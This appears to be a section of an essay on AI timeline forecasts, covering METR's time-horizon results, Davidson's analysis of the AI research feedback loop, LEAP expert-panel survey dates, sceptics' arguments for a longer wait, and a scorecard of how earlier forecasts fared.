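The main objection to these forecasts is that experiments need chips as well as ideas. Suppose researchers spend half of each project thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55% of the time it used to. Even if the thinking and coding took no time at all, the project would still take half as long as before.

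Cotra's second step assumes instead that clever researchers can get by with fewer experiments, so that more labour always helps. The two assumptions give similar answers now and very different ones later. The table shows the overall rate of progress compared with the old rate, if computing power and better methods used to contribute equally:

| Researchers' speed-up | If labour can make up for scarce experiments | If half of each project is waiting |
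|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 1.5 |

METR's best guess of about two favours the left-hand column, but its range of 1.3 to 3 includes both figures in the first row. We therefore can't infer much from today's evidence about the second row, on which the prediction of superintelligence depends.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sorts out what the evidence does bear on. He splits the feedback loop into three stages and asks how much stronger each one now looks:

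- **Better models provide more research labour.** Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate improvement in models brought a large increase in useful labour.
- **More labour produces more total research effort.** He raises his estimate only a little. Progress roughly doubled without extra growth in computing power, which rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but a bottleneck could still appear later.
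- **More research effort produces better models.** This also looks slightly stronger, since some of the recent speed-up came simply because progress had become easier.

Davidson concludes that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but that nobody can yet tell whether an explosion of progress would follow. For example, some methods may work only in very large models, in which case researchers would have to wait for larger data centres, however fast they could think. He expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he doesn't think people could handle even that pace.

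This seems the most careful reading of the METR report. It separates two predictions that are easy to confuse, and only the prediction of early automation has much direct evidence for it.

### What a panel of experts expects

Surveys give much later dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026.

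The survey counted artificial general intelligence as achieved only once a company sells a system that can outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as paying a person.

The panel estimated how likely it was that most LEAP members would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert put this at 80%, and so did the median superforecaster. The panel then gave dates on the assumption that it would happen:

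| | Experts |
|---|---|
| 25% chance by | 2039 |
| 50% chance by | 2050 |
| 75% chance by | 2065 |

The superforecasters' median was 2047.

People often quote 2050 as the experts' date for human-level AI, but that date doesn't account for the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Multiplying the medians, a rough method, gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The year by which the panel thinks agreement is more likely than not would be closer to 2057.

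The question's design pushes the dates later in other ways. The standard covers every occupation, so AI could do nearly all office work and still fall short because of one profession. A model that a company uses internally doesn't count until it goes on sale. Panelists also have to predict when their colleagues will agree, which may be well after the event, given how little agreement there was about GPT-6 Astra. A footnote to the published results defines the standard differently, as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This version requires more skill but covers less of the work, so it's unclear how consistently people understood the question.

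But LEAP and the AI Futures Project disagree mostly about what will happen, rather than how they define human-level AI. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that a system will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028, a standard about as demanding as LEAP's.

The panel answered before most of the year's striking results. It also predicted METR's time horizons at 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. The experts gave even odds of reaching 8 hours by 2030, while superforecasters gave even odds of reaching it by 2028. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from the Mythos figure to 8 hours in five months.

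### The case for a longer wait

Some people who expect a long wait think benchmarks measure the wrong thing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric power because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace. After a better model is invented, companies still have to build products on it and organisations have to change how they work, which they do slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

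Much of this argument concerns the effects of AI, and a system could match people in a laboratory long before most firms used it. But part of it concerns ability. Developers of driverless cars had to learn from years on real roads, and they could expand only as fast as safety allowed. If other jobs also depend on knowledge that people gain only on the job, AI can't learn them from text and automatic tests alone. METR's results on judgement fit this view, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that they didn't surprise him.

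The researcher Ege Erdil doubts that research ability alone can set off an intelligence explosion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in 2025. Besiroglu argued that calling the coming change an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Horsepower increased enormously, but so did much else, and no single input drove the rest. On this view, AI needs more chips, more data and more experience across the economy, all of which take time to build up.

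In a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil, a prominent sceptic of short timelines, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He still saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Patel had changed his mind two weeks earlier. For much of the year he would have guessed that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason.

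Whether that is a good reason depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. The two are similar in that researchers can measure whether a new training method improved a model. But they also have to decide which methods are worth an expensive test and what a surprising result means. The best models were only borderline on METR's evaluation-design task, which is closer to that kind of work. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for the parts of AI research that a program can score than for the rest, and weaker still for law or management.

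### How well earlier forecasts did

Forecasts for 2040 can't be tested for years, but many shorter-term ones already can. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

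Todd, who belongs to the LEAP panel, scored himself too:

| Question | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | on track in October |
| Combined revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | possibly too high |

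AI advanced in mathematics sooner than nearly everyone expected. In December 2024, the median estimate in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a result before the end of 2027.

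People who study AI professionally made similar mistakes. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours, up from about five for the previous model. The working-week time horizon in METR's November update is close to her 80th-percentile forecast of 40 hours, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

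This record is a good reason to distrust slow forecasts of benchmark scores and a mild reason to move LEAP's dates earlier, since many of the same people made both kinds of forecast. Most of them expected an 80% horizon of 3 hours about eight months later than it arrived, and their FrontierMath forecasts were years too late, so they may have misjudged the pace of progress in general.

But one forecaster's misses aren't always separate pieces of evidence. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so that single mistake made several of his forecasts too low. He had corrected it by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Someone who now moves a corrected forecast earlier to make up for the old error would be adjusting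 for the same error twice.

The record also mostly covers things that are easy to score within 18 months. Forecasters did better on slower and messier questions. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The most aggressive scenario, *AI 2027*, was somewhat too fast, as events moved at 70% to 90% of its pace.

Over a longer period, people have instead predicted progress too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon had seen early programs prove theorems, and he took this as a sign that machines would soon be able to do the rest of human work.
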